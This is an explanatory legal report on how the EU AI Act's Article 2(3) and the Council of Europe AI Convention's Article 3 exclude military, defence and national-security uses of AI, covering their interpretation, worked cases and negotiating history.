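# Military and national-security exclusions in the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe AI Convention

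## What are the two instruments, and why does their scope matter?

The EU AI Act is a European Union law that sets rules for developing, selling and using artificial intelligence (AI). The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the Convention) is an international treaty meant to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Both date from 2024. The AI Act was the first comprehensive law on AI, and the Convention was the first binding treaty on it.

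The EU AI Act and the Council of Europe AI Convention both exclude defence and national security, but in different ways. The AI Act, as reproduced in Mishcon's *Article 2*, does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Convention excludes national defence entirely, but lets each state choose whether to apply it to national security.

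### Two organisations with similar names

The European Union is a union of 27 states that have handed part of their law-making power to common institutions. The Council of Europe is a separate and older body. Ten states founded it in 1949 to uphold human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it now has 46 members: all the EU states, plus others such as the United Kingdom, Turkey, Switzerland and Ukraine. It can't legislate for any of them. What it does is draft treaties, of which the European Convention on Human Rights is the best known. Its treaties on cybercrime and data protection have also gained traction well outside Europe, as Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, points out. (To make matters worse for the newcomer, there is also a Council of the European Union, usually just "the Council". That one is an EU institution, where ministers of the 27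 governments meet and vote.)

The two organisations produce different kinds of law. An EU regulation is law in every member state from the day it applies, without any action by national parliaments, and regulators can fine companies that break it. A Council of Europe treaty binds only the states that choose to join it. A state signs the treaty to signal its intent, then consents to be bound by ratifying it, which usually needs a vote in the national parliament. It must then carry out the treaty through its own laws and agencies.

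An ordinary convention contains fairly concrete obligations and gives rights to people or companies, whereas a framework convention sets out broad principles and leaves states a lot of room in how they meet them. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, notes that framework conventions are the exception among Council of Europe treaties, and traces the case for using one here to a feasibility study of December 2020. The reasons given in the study were that detailed duties for AI might be premature, that rigid rules might obstruct innovation, and that more states would agree to be bound by something general.

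### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, untargeted scraping of the internet to build facial recognition databases, and (since this month) apps that generate sexual images of people without their consent. High-risk uses, such as sorting job applicants, scoring exams or running safety components in transport, are legal if the system meets a list of requirements. Some other systems carry only transparency duties, and the law does not regulate the rest. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which others can build into their own products. The most capable of these models carry extra duties because the law treats them as a "systemic risk".

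These rules bind providers, who develop a system and put it on the EU market, and deployers, who use one in their work. They apply to public bodies as well as companies. Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*, contrasts these binding rules with the ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations that made up most AI governance elsewhere.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 but applies in stages. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, the first bans took effect in February 2025, the chapter on general-purpose models in August 2025, and most of the remaining rules in August 2026, when enforcement also began. As of December 2026, the high-risk rules, which are the largest block of the Act's duties, do not yet apply to anyone. An amending law of July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them until December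 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI inside certain products that EU safety law already regulates, partly because the technical standards were late.

### What the Convention requires

The Council of Europe (2024) opened the Convention, which has 36 articles, for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Each party must "adopt or maintain" measures to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout a system's life. The Convention sets out principles such as transparency, accountability, non-discrimination, privacy and reliability. It also requires parties to assess and reduce risks, and to provide remedies for people whose rights an AI system has violated. It does not list forbidden systems, but each party must consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban, and decides this for itself.

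The treaty's duties fall on states. Each party must apply the treaty to its public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other companies, it must "address risks and impacts" and file a declaration on how it intends to do so. It can apply the treaty's principles to them, as Norway has promised, or take "other appropriate measures", as Ukraine has chosen to do. The treaty's Explanatory Report (Council of Europe, 2024) adds that these measures may be voluntary and that the treaty is not meant to create new human rights. The report helps readers understand the treaty but isn't an authoritative interpretation of it.

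Enforcement of the Convention is light compared with the AI Act, with no treaty court and no fines. Each party names an independent domestic body to oversee compliance, and reports to a conference of the parties within two years and periodically after that. If two parties disagree about what the treaty means, they negotiate.

The Convention is not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. In October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026 (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). Bosnia and Herzegovina ratified on 28 October, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). The Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties*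 (2026) for November listed no further ratifications by the 26th, leaving the treaty three short.

When the EU ratified the Convention, it declared that it would apply the Convention's principles to private actors through the AI Act. Hoxtell reports that EU officials knew from the start of negotiations that complying with the AI Act would satisfy the treaty, so they could accept a vaguer treaty in exchange for more signatories. The AI Act is therefore the text that matters for a company in an EU state, while the Convention matters most in places with no such law.

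### How each text came about

For an EU law of this kind, the European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts a proposal. The Council and the European Parliament then each work out their own version. In the Council, national officials go through the text in working groups, the member states' ambassadors (a committee known as Coreper) settle most of what remains, and ministers adopt the result. In the Parliament, committees amend the proposal and the full chamber votes. Small teams from the three institutions then negotiate a compromise text in closed meetings called trilogues. The Parliament and the Council must both approve the outcome. The Council can do so by a qualified majority, which requires at least 55% of member states representing at least 65% of the population, so no single government has a veto.

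In 2022 the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, set up a Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) to negotiate the treaty. The 46 member states had votes. Eleven observer states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, took part without a vote, as did 68 representatives of civil society and industry. China was absent. The European Commission represented the EU, but first needed the Council of the EU to authorise it to negotiate and give it instructions, called negotiating directives. Hoxtell, drawing on interviews, writes that Commission officials deliberately slowed the CAI down until they had these directives, and that the Commission and the United States then dominated the talks, although neither had a vote.

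The two negotiations took place in parallel, as the dates below show. The AI Act dates come from europeansources.info, and the Convention dates from Hoxtell and the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* page.

| When | AI Act | Convention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | Commission publishes its proposal | A preparatory committee outlines possible elements of a treaty |
| April 2022 | | CAI meets for the first time |
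| Late 2022 | Council adopts its position (6 December) | Council authorises the Commission to negotiate (November) |
| First half of 2023 | Parliament adopts its position (14 June) | CAI releases its revised "zero draft", the first text (February); talks start in earnest (spring) |
| December 2023 | Negotiators reach an informal agreement (9 December) | CAI holds its eighth meeting (5–8 December) |
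| March 2024 | Parliament approves the text (13 March) | CAI completes the text (meeting of 11–14 March) |
| May 2024 | Council approves the text (21 May) | Committee of Ministers adopts the treaty (17 May) |

Because the two instruments were negotiated differently, more is known about who wanted what in the AI Act than in the Convention. The Commission, the Council and the Parliament each published a text of the AI Act before they started bargaining, so comparing the three shows where a change first appeared. The CAI released four drafts of the Convention, but a group open only to states did the drafting confidentially. Stoyanova found nothing about individual states' positions in the public records of the plenary meetings. Accounts of the Convention's exclusions therefore depend heavily on leaks and interviews.

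### Military, defence, national security, law enforcement

The scope of both instruments depends on four terms that people often use loosely: military, defence, national security and law enforcement. Suppose four users have the same image-recognition system. An air force that uses it to pick out targets has a military purpose. A defence ministry that uses it to inspect parts from an arms supplier has a defence purpose, a somewhat wider category that includes the ministries, procurement and industry behind the armed forces. An intelligence service that uses it to follow a suspected spy through a city is doing national-security work, which means protecting the state against serious threats and often falls to civilian agencies. A police force that uses it to find a burglar is doing law enforcement, which both instruments cover. One of the AI Act's nine bans specifically restricts police use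 of real-time facial recognition and similar methods in public places.

Here, the purpose determines whether the exclusion applies, whoever the user is. A private contractor running the spy-tracking system for the intelligence service is doing national security work, just as the service would be.

National security is hard to separate from law enforcement. Planting a bomb, for example, is a crime and can also be a threat to the state. According to the Explanatory Report, the Convention covers ordinary police work, including work against "threats to public security", but only so long as national security interests "are not at stake". Under that wording, an investigation could leave the treaty's scope partway through, even if the detectives and their software stayed the same. The Convention doesn't define national security (it defines only "artificial intelligence system"), so its scope depends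 a good deal on who decides what counts as national security.

### Why scope would matter for a limit on catastrophic risk

Neither instrument caps the total risk from AI. Some proposed international agreements would, and the two exclusions are interesting partly as a precedent for them. This report calls such a cap a frontier risk limit, meaning an internationally agreed ceiling on the risk of catastrophe from developing or using frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day).

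A simple version would be a yearly probability. Suppose governments agree that all frontier AI work combined may carry at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year. Suppose the limit covers five companies, each with a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000. If the risks are independent, the total is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which is close to the sum of the risks when they are small. The five companies' combined risk is about 1 in 20,000, half the limit.

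Now add one military programme that the limit doesn't cover, running a risk of 1 in 1,000. The total is now about 10.5 in 10,000, more than ten times the ceiling, and every developer under the limit is still in full compliance. Over a century at constant rates, the agreed ceiling would mean a cumulative risk of about 1%. The actual figure would be about 10%. (These numbers are only for illustration. Nobody can measure such probabilities this precisely.)

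The example assumes that the military programme is the riskiest one, and it might not be. If governments trained no frontier models and only bought them from companies that the limit did cover, leaving states out would do much less harm, though an army's use of the model could still add risk. Including state developers could also make governments less willing to sign. Some that would accept a ceiling for companies may refuse one that lets foreigners inspect their defence programmes, and if the main military powers don't sign, the limit won't bind their companies either.

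The AI Act and the Convention are imperfect evidence of which way that trade-off would go. The Act grew out of product-safety law and the Convention out of human rights law, and the governments that negotiated them were not bargaining over limits on catastrophic risk.

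## What exactly does each instrument leave out?

The AI Act's exclusion is in Article 2(3), which has three clauses. A competence clause protects the powers of the member states, a main clause excludes AI systems sold or used for military, defence or national security purposes, and an output clause excludes some systems that are kept outside the EU when only their results are used in it. Recital 24, in the Act's preamble, explains how lawmakers intended the exclusion to work. A recital helps a court interpret an article but can't override it, and here the two don't quite match. The amending law of July 2026 changed two other paragraphs of Article 2 and added one, but did not change Article 2(3).

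### Article 2(3) of the AI Act

Under the competence clause, the Act does not apply to areas outside EU law and does not, "in any event", affect the member states' competences (legal powers to act) in national security. The wording, which Mishcon reproduces, protects those powers without listing any activities. A government could therefore argue that applying the Act to a system would interfere with its power to protect the state, even if the system didn't meet the tests for exclusion in the rest of Article 2(3).

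It's unclear whether that argument would succeed. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) quote a ruling by the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, that a national measure does not escape EU law just because its aim is national security. The protected power is also limited to national security, so a defence ministry has to rely on the main clause or show that its activity is outside EU law altogether.

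The main clause removes AI systems from the Act "where and in so far" as someone places them on the market, puts them into service or uses them exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Those are three different events:

- Placing a system on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time as part of a business, whether or not the customer pays. Online access counts.
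- Putting it into service means supplying it to a user for first use, or starting to use a system built in-house.
- The Act doesn't define use, which the European Commission takes to cover any deployment after that.

Because "or" joins "placed on the market", "put into service" and "used" in the AI Act's exclusion, the Act can cover the sale of a system without covering a particular use of it. The words "in so far" similarly exclude only the military part of a system's life.

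"Exclusively" is harder to interpret. On a strict reading, the Act excludes a system only if nobody has ever sold it or used it for anything else, so an army that bought ordinary commercial software would have to comply with the Act. On a looser reading, the word applies to each sale and use separately, so the army's use is excluded as long as it is purely military.

Recital 24, in the text that the Council of the European Union published, supports the looser reading. Its first sentence describes the exclusion without the word "exclusively". Its last sentence puts a system outside the Act when someone sells it for civilian or police purposes and an army then uses it for military ones. The article's wording also allows this reading, since use is one of the three events and "exclusively" can apply to it. The looser reading is therefore probably correct, and it makes the exclusion considerably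 wider than "exclusively" first suggests.

The AI Act's main exclusion clause applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so it covers contractors as well as agencies. However, under the Commission's guidelines, the Act does apply to the activities of Europol, the EU's police agency, and Frontex, its border agency.

The output clause exempts AI systems that have not been placed on the market or put into service in the EU, if their output is used there only for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption is needed because the Act normally applies to providers and deployers outside the EU when their system's output is used inside it. According to recital 22, that rule stops companies from avoiding the Act by running a high-risk system abroad and sending only the results to the EU. Without the exemption, a firm in Virginia that used AI to analyse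 satellite images there and sent its findings to a European defence ministry would have to comply.

### When a system changes purpose or has two

Suppose an army lends a civilian rescue service its system for spotting people in drone footage during a weekend of flooding. The Act applies to the rescue work, because Recital 24 covers temporary as well as permanent changes of purpose and mentions humanitarian purposes. Under the recital, whoever uses the system for the new purpose is responsible for making it comply, unless it already does. The Commission's guidelines add that compliance must be verified before the new use begins.

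If the new use counts as high-risk, the Act requires the rescue service to produce technical documentation and check the training data, which only the developer may be able to do. Under Article 25, when someone turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one, the original provider must normally cooperate and hand over the necessary information. But it isn't clear that this duty binds an arms company whose system was outside the Act when the company delivered it. If it doesn't, the rescue service might be unable to meet its legal obligation.

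If an army buys a commercial AI system and uses it for military purposes, that use is outside the EU AI Act, whether or not the army modifies the system. The seller still has to comply with the Act for the product it offers to civilians.

A company may also sell a dual-use system, meaning one intended from the start for both excluded and non-excluded purposes. The Act covers such a system, and the company must meet all of the provider's duties. Military and intelligence customers can still use the system without being subject to the Act, so they would not owe the deployer's duties, such as assigning a person to oversee a high-risk system. They would still get some benefit from the law, since they would be buying a documented and tested product.

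The AI Act's military exclusion gives companies a reason to keep military products separate. If a company sells one version of a system to everyone, that version has to comply with the Act. If it makes a second version and sells it only to armies, the second version is outside the Act, even if the two are nearly identical.

### Official guidance on "exclusively"

The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 are the fullest official account of the exclusion. They concern the Act's banned practices, but Article 2(3) applies to the whole Act, so the same reading should hold for its other rules. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

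The Commission's guidelines don't define "exclusively"; they mostly repeat recital 24 and add examples. A company that offers face recognition for both law enforcement and national security must comply with the Act. An intelligence agency that uses live face recognition to gather intelligence is outside the Act, and so is a private operator that does this on the agency's instructions. *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a summary in the European criminal law journal eucrim, reports that the Commission wants the exclusions interpreted narrowly so that they don't undermine the Act's protective aims.

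The Commission takes its definition of "national security" from the Court of Justice. It covers protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, including against activities that could seriously destabilise the country. The Court gives terrorism as an example. Road safety and the organisation of the courts don't qualify.

Counter-terrorism can count as either national security, which the Act excludes, or law enforcement, which it covers. The Act defines law enforcement to include preventing threats to public security, and its ban on live face recognition by police has an exception for preventing terrorist attacks. Lawmakers would not have needed that exception if all counter-terrorism were national security and so outside the Act. According to Verfassungsblog, a legal commentary site, the difficulty of separating national from public security may limit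 the exclusion's effect.

The word "exclusively" may narrow the AI Act's national-security exclusion. If a police force uses a camera system both to solve crimes and to protect the state, the use isn't exclusively for national security, so the Act should cover it. The police force's government could still rely on the competence clause, and the guidelines don't explain what would happen then.

The European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a page of questions and answers for the public, states the rule more loosely, exempting systems that are "exclusively designed" for military, defence or national security purposes. Companies should go by the Act's wording, because design is not one of the three events in Article 2(3), and a design test would wrongly cover some systems and wrongly exempt others. Under that test, a commercial tool that a spy agency buys would stay covered because its developer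 designed it for other customers, and an army system would stay exempt even if police later used it.

### Article 3 of the Convention

The Convention deals with defence in a single sentence, Article 3(4): "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." The Explanatory Report says that the wording comes from the Council of Europe's Statute and that other international law still covers the use of AI in defence. The sentence does not include the word "exclusively", and "relating to" is broad enough that it could cover a good deal of procurement and research.

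Under Article 3(2) of the Council of Europe Convention, a party "shall not be required to apply" the treaty to activities related to protecting its national security interests. The exemption is optional, so a government may choose to apply the treaty to those activities anyway.

The Convention also differs from the AI Act in exempting activities rather than systems. The drafters understood a system's lifecycle to run from planning and data collection through testing and use to retirement, and the exemption could apply at some stages and not others. The Explanatory Report says the exemption applies "only if and insofar" as the activities relate to national security. The Convention therefore still covers dual-use systems to the extent that they have some other purpose. The report contains no similar passage about dual-use systems in defence, though the same approach would make sense there.

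Governments seem able to exempt operations with overlapping purposes more easily under the Convention than under the AI Act. The Act covers a use that serves both policing and national security, because that use isn't "exclusively" for national security. The Convention requires only that the activity be "related to" national security, so even police work can be exempt once national security is at stake.

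The national-security exemption is optional, but that probably makes little difference at first. The Convention requires a declaration on private companies but not on national security (Council of Europe, 2024), so a government could apply the Convention to its intelligence services one year and stop the next without telling anyone.

The difference between the treaty's national security and defence exclusions matters more for later changes in coverage. The conference of the parties could recommend that governments extend the treaty's principles to some national security work, and willing governments could do so immediately. Covering defence would require an amendment, which enters into force only after every party has accepted it. Such an amendment would also face an obstacle in the Council of Europe's Statute, which places defence outside the organisation's remit.

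### Is the "understanding" an enforceable condition?

The Convention's national security exemption comes "with the understanding that" the activities are consistent with applicable international law, including human rights obligations, and respect the state's own democratic institutions and processes. If this is a condition, an intelligence service that violates human rights loses the exemption, and the whole Convention applies to what it is doing. If it is only a reminder, the service has broken some other law but is still exempt from the Convention.

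The wording of Article 3(2) supports reading it as a reminder, not a condition. The drafters wrote clear conditions elsewhere in the treaty. A federal state may limit some of its obligations "provided that" the Convention applies to its central government, and research on unreleased systems is outside the treaty "unless" the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Article 3(2) uses neither term. The equally authentic French text has *étant entendu que* ("it being understood that"), which is no stronger than the English.

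The Explanatory Report says that national security activities "must nevertheless" be consistent with international law. This looks like a duty, but the reason given is that other treaties, such as the European Convention on Human Rights, already cover national security. The report then lists the usual tests for interfering with a right. The interference must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, and be necessary and proportionate where the relevant treaty requires it. These tests would apply even without Article 3(2). Article 21 of the AI Convention separately preserves all existing human rights obligations (Council of Europe, 2024, English text).

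A reasonable argument against this reading is that lawyers usually assume every phrase in a treaty has some effect, and on the reminder reading this one has almost none. The reference to democratic institutions might add a new duty, since it goes beyond human rights law. However, the Explanatory Report ties even that reference to each state's domestic legislation, so a government would mostly be promising to follow its own laws.

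Suppose that a court or a fellow party did treat the understanding as a condition. Someone would still need a way to enforce it, and the Convention offers little:

- A government that doesn't apply the Convention to its intelligence service can tell the domestic oversight body that there are no obligations to check.
- The parties' periodic reports cover only Article 3(1), so they don't have to mention how a party uses the exemption in Article 3(2).
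- Another party could start a dispute, but that would probably lead to little more than negotiation or a recommendation from the conference of the parties.

The protections available outside the Convention depend on the country. People in any of the 46 Council of Europe member states can take a complaint about surveillance to the European Court of Human Rights, as they could before the Convention existed. People in the United States, Canada and Japan have no comparable international court. "Applicable international law" also means the law that binds the particular state, so the phrase requires more of some parties than of others.

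Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls Article 3(2) a "blanket exemption". The phrase overstates the text, since parties may still choose to apply the treaty and remain bound by other law. But it is roughly accurate about the Convention's own power, because the treaty does little to constrain a government that uses the exemption.

### Why the EU calls national security "excluded"

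EU documents describe the Convention differently. Recital 4 of the Council of the European Union's July 2025 draft, *Council Decision on the conclusion, on behalf of the European Union*, describes activities related to national security as "excluded from the scope of the Convention". Recital 4 of the Commission's earlier proposal, reproduced by EU Monitor, also uses the word "excluded". The explanation attached to that proposal (European Commission, 2025) uses it too, but keeps the understanding about human rights and democratic institutions, which the recital omits.

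Article 3(4) of the Council of Europe Convention puts defence outside the treaty's scope, but Article 3(2) uses plainly different words for national security. The drafters could have covered both in one sentence if they had wanted the same result, so it is wrong to say that the treaty excludes both.

For the EU itself, though, the word is nearly accurate. The EU's founding treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state, so the EU has no power to apply the Convention to it. Under the draft, the EU would also carry out the Convention only through the AI Act and other EU law, and the AI Act has its own exclusion.

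The draft has a less obvious effect on the 27 member states. According to recital 5, only the EU should become a party, because the Convention overlaps so heavily with existing EU rules. But the option in Article 3(2) belongs to parties. A member state that isn't one can't use the Convention to place its intelligence service under the treaty's principles, and the EU, which would be a party, can't do it for them. For those 27 states, the optional exemption would work as an exclusion. (A member state could still pass a national law with the same content. The draft also contains a fallback under which member states might join alongside the EU, if the EU fails to get 27 votes in the conference of the parties.)

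Under the draft, the Commission, which would represent the EU at the conference, also "should refrain from discussing or taking any position" on national security activities. If the conference debated what the understanding in Article 3(2) requires, the EU would therefore have nothing to contribute, even though it hopes to hold 27 votes.

### Four cases

The table shows how both texts apply to four examples. The Convention column assumes that the treaty is in force and that the country concerned is a party to it.

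| Case | AI Act | Convention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A targeting system that its maker sells only to an army | Outside | Outside (defence) |
| A commercial face-recognition tool that an intelligence agency uses, and later the police | Sale covered; agency's use outside; police use covered | Government may exempt the agency's use; police use covered unless national security is at stake |
| An army's navigation system that a civilian firm later buys | Outside at first, covered from the civilian sale | Outside at first; civilian use covered if it could affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law |
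| A foreign system whose output goes only to a defence ministry | Outside | Outside (defence) |

The targeting system is sold and used exclusively for military purposes, so neither its maker nor the army has any obligations for it under the AI Act. One reason for this exclusion, given in recital 24, is that public international law is the better framework for AI in the use of lethal force. If the maker later offered the same software to police, the Act would cover that offer.

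The face-recognition tool shows how much the answer can change while the technology stays the same. Its seller is a provider under the AI Act and must comply, though the high-risk rules don't apply yet. The intelligence agency can run the tool live on a crowded street without regard to the Act. When police do the same thing to find a suspect, the Act's ban applies. They need a national law that permits one of the narrow exceptions, such as searching for a kidnapping victim, and prior authorisation from a judge or an independent authority. (In urgent cases they can request it within 24 hours. Denmark and Ireland have opt-outs from this ban.)

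Neither the Act nor the guidelines settle what happens if the agency runs the search and passes a name to the police. Recital 24 brings a system into scope when someone uses it for law enforcement, but the police would say that they never used the system, and the agency would say that it used the system only for national security. Passing on names this way would be an obvious way round the ban, so a court that reads the exclusion narrowly might look at why the agency ran the search. Under the Convention, the government could simply claim that national security was at stake.

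The AI Act applies to the navigation system from the moment the seller offers it for civilian use. The seller then becomes an ordinary provider, so the civilian firm, unlike the rescue service, doesn't have to take on all the duties. But the Act itself may add little. A route planner for delivery vans would probably have no significant duties under it, and if the system helps to steer an aircraft, most of the requirements would come through aviation law. The Convention covers only systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, so it might not apply to the civilian version, though a system that records where drivers go could be covered.

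The output clause exempts the foreign system from the AI Act as long as the ministry uses the results exclusively for military purposes. If the ministry forwards the satellite analysis to a civilian flood agency, the firm abroad could come under EU law because of its customer's actions. The firm has a defence in Recital 22, which refers to output that is "intended to be used" in the EU. The firm intended only a military use, and a careful supplier would write that limit into the contract.

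The Convention has no output clause, because its duties fall on states. The firm's home government would have to address the risks from the firm's work, unless the work is a matter of national defence. Article 3(4) doesn't specify whose defence, so it probably covers work for another country's defence ministry. Article 3(2) is narrower, exempting activities that protect a party's *own* national security interests. If the customer were a foreign intelligence service, the firm's home government would have to argue that the work also protected its own country. That would be easy if the service belonged to a close ally, and much harder if the firm were selling surveillance tools to a distant government.

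## How did the AI Act's exclusion grow from military use to all national security?

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 excluded military AI but did not mention national security. The Council added national security seven months later and widened the exclusion considerably during 2022. Parliament resisted in the final talks of December 2023 but mostly lost. Nine governments had asked for a similar exclusion within about six months of the proposal, and the Council's eventual wording is much closer to Sweden's suggestion than to France's, though press accounts tend to credit France, which did fight hard for the exclusion.

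The Presidency of the Council passes from one government to the next every six months, and whoever holds it writes the drafts that the others discuss. Article 2(3) changed as follows:

| Date | Text | What it excluded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal | Systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes" |
| November 2021 | Slovenian Presidency's draft | The same, but for "military or national security purposes" |
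| July 2022 | Czech Presidency's draft | "Activities concerning military, defence or national security", whoever carries them out |
| December 2022 | Council's position | Systems supplied or used for such activities, without the word "exclusively" |
| June 2024 | Final Act | Systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" |

### The Commission's silence on national security

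The Commission's recital 12 limited the military exclusion to uses that fell under the EU's common foreign and security policy, which made it narrower than the exclusion in the article. *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022), a paper by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), points out that the treaty rules on that policy never define "military purposes". They mention military assets, advice and capabilities, among other things, and also cover peacekeeping and humanitarian missions. It was hard to tell whether the Act would apply if soldiers on a peacekeeping mission used face recognition on a crowd.

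Governments disagreed about what the proposal's silence on national security meant. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) is a table of written comments from 17 member states. According to France, the Commission thought that national security was outside the Act "by nature", so there was nothing to exclude. The Czech government read the proposal as leaving an intelligence service's AI system outside the Act only if the service built it in-house. A system the service bought would be a product on the market and have to comply like any other, which the Czech government called "not acceptable".

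How much the exclusion grew depends on whose reading of the proposal was right. On the Commission's reading, the Council's first step only put an existing exclusion into writing, while on the Czech reading it took a whole class of customers out of a product-safety law. The Czech reading seems to fit the proposal better, because the proposal's rules applied to products and it had no general exception for particular buyers. ECNL wanted the opposite outcome from the Czechs but also saw the proposal as a set of minimum rules for products, and argued that those rules should also apply to systems with possible national-security uses.

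### The reasons governments gave

Slovenia, which held the Presidency in the second half of 2021, asked for comments on the first 29 articles by 26 October. Nine of the 17 governments in the table wanted the Act to exclude national security or at least to preserve their powers over it: Belgium, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, France, Latvia, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The number may be higher because the Council removed some passages next to Article 2(3) before releasing the table.

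Member states that wanted national security excluded most often cited legal competence. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state, and Belgium, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain said little more than that. Estonia added that national security was closely linked to military matters, and gave the example of AI that intelligence agencies use.

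If the treaty already kept national security out, the Act didn't need to mention it. Sweden and France wanted an explicit exclusion partly because they didn't trust the Court of Justice to read the treaty that way. Sweden cited recent judgments and concluded that the treaty article alone might not keep national-security measures outside an EU law. France reported that "several institutions" feared the Court would depart from the Commission's view unless the Act expressly mentioned national security.

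Other reasons were practical:

- **Dual use.** Sweden wrote that most AI systems for defence or national security are dual-use, and that developers make very few exclusively for those purposes. The Czechs made the same point with an air and space defence system that could also be used against an asteroid on a collision course. Under the Commission's wording, either government could have found that its exclusion covered almost nothing. The Czechs wanted to replace "exclusively" with "predominantly" for national security and defence.
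- **Contractors.** Denmark and Sweden wanted the exclusion to apply to private companies as well as state bodies.
- **Secrecy.** Denmark asked for a clause protecting information whose disclosure would harm national security or defence. France wanted a recital to similar effect, and another stating that the Act was not intended to stop security forces from adapting their AI tools to those that criminals use.

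The public part of France's request was milder than some of the other requests. France proposed a recital making the Act "without prejudice" to Article 4(2) and said it was open to different phrasing.

Malta was the clearest dissenter. It wanted the Act to cover even military systems, with exemptions only after a public consultation and an assessment of the effects on human rights. Slovakia worried that the EU might lack the power to regulate what private companies supply to national-security bodies, and asked the Council's lawyers for an opinion. Finland only wanted the relationship clarified.

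Slovenia's draft of 29 November 2021, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), added the words "or national security" and kept "exclusively". It cited Article 4(2) to justify the addition and did not mention the Court. For military systems, Slovenia replaced the link to the common foreign and security policy with the argument that public international law was the better framework for lethal force and other military activities. It also accepted Estonia's point that the Act applies if someone uses a military system for another purpose.

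### How the Council widened the exclusion in 2022

In March 2022 the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and seven other organisations, including European Digital Rights and Access Now, asked lawmakers to confine the military exclusion to operations by military forces under the common foreign and security policy, and to make any exemption for national security subject to existing EU law. The Council adopted neither proposal.

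France held the Presidency of the Council of the EU from January to June 2022. According to the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), France redrafted the parts of the Act that Slovenia had not reached and presented a full text on 17 June. That text did not widen the exclusion in Article 2(3), which still covered only systems "developed or used exclusively" for military or national security purposes.

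The Czech Republic next held the presidency of the Council of the EU. Its *Presidency options paper for the policy orientation debate* (2022) reported that "a vast majority in the Council" strongly supported an explicit exclusion of national security, although some governments wanted the concept clarified. The paper offered four versions of the text, all of which excluded national security. Governments could keep the existing sentence, delete "exclusively", replace "developed or used" with "placed on the market or put into service", or make both changes. The Czech presidency warned that deleting "exclusively" could make it unclear which systems were excluded.

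Removing "developed" had a limited effect because the Czechs already considered development to be outside the Act, but it did move the test from the developer's purpose to the purpose for which the system was supplied.

Governments debated the options on 5 July, and the Presidency chose those with the widest support, according to the Council of the EU. The exclusion in the resulting draft went further than any of the four options. Biometric Update's *Czech presidency hopes to shape AI Act* quotes the exclusion as covering "activities concerning military, defence or national security, regardless of the type of entity", and says certain member states had requested the clarification.

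Sweden had proposed nearly the same thing nine months earlier. Its version excluded activities outside EU law "and in any event activities concerning national security and defence", whether or not a state actor carried them out. Sweden had modelled this on the Council's draft of the e-Privacy Regulation, a separate proposal on the confidentiality of electronic communications. The Czechs had quoted that draft in their own comments too. The Council was therefore reusing language its members had already accepted for another law. In Tech Policy Press' *Europe Advances Its AI Act*, Luca Bertuzzi, a journalist who covered the negotiations, called such exemptions "a recurring thing in EU legislation" and named France as one of the countries behind them.

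The July wording still left some doubt about systems that an agency bought off the shelf. In October, PYMNTS, a business news site, reported that the fourth draft extended the exclusion beyond placing systems on the market to any use of them. For example, an intelligence service might use a commercial translation program that is also sold to the public. Under the Slovenian text, the service would probably have had to follow the Act, because the program was neither developed nor used exclusively for national security. The October text excluded the service's own use, regardless of how other customers used the program.

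The Council's final version dropped "exclusively" and excluded systems "if and insofar" as they were supplied or used for the listed activities, "with or without modification". This partly addressed the Czech warning about ambiguity, because the Act could now cover a system for some purposes but not others. The Council also added the output clause and a recital containing the rule on dual-use systems that is now in recital 24.

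The same recital gives the governments' reasons most fully. For military and defence purposes, the Council relied on Article 4(2) and on its earlier argument about public international law. For national security, it again cited Article 4(2) and added the "specific nature and operational needs" of the work and the national rules that already apply to it. The operational argument is the only one that doesn't depend on who has the power to legislate or which other law applies, and the Council didn't explain it. The Council may have had in mind concerns like Denmark's about disclosing information. A high-risk system needs technical documentation that regulators can inspect, and an intelligence service might not want outsiders to know what its system can do.

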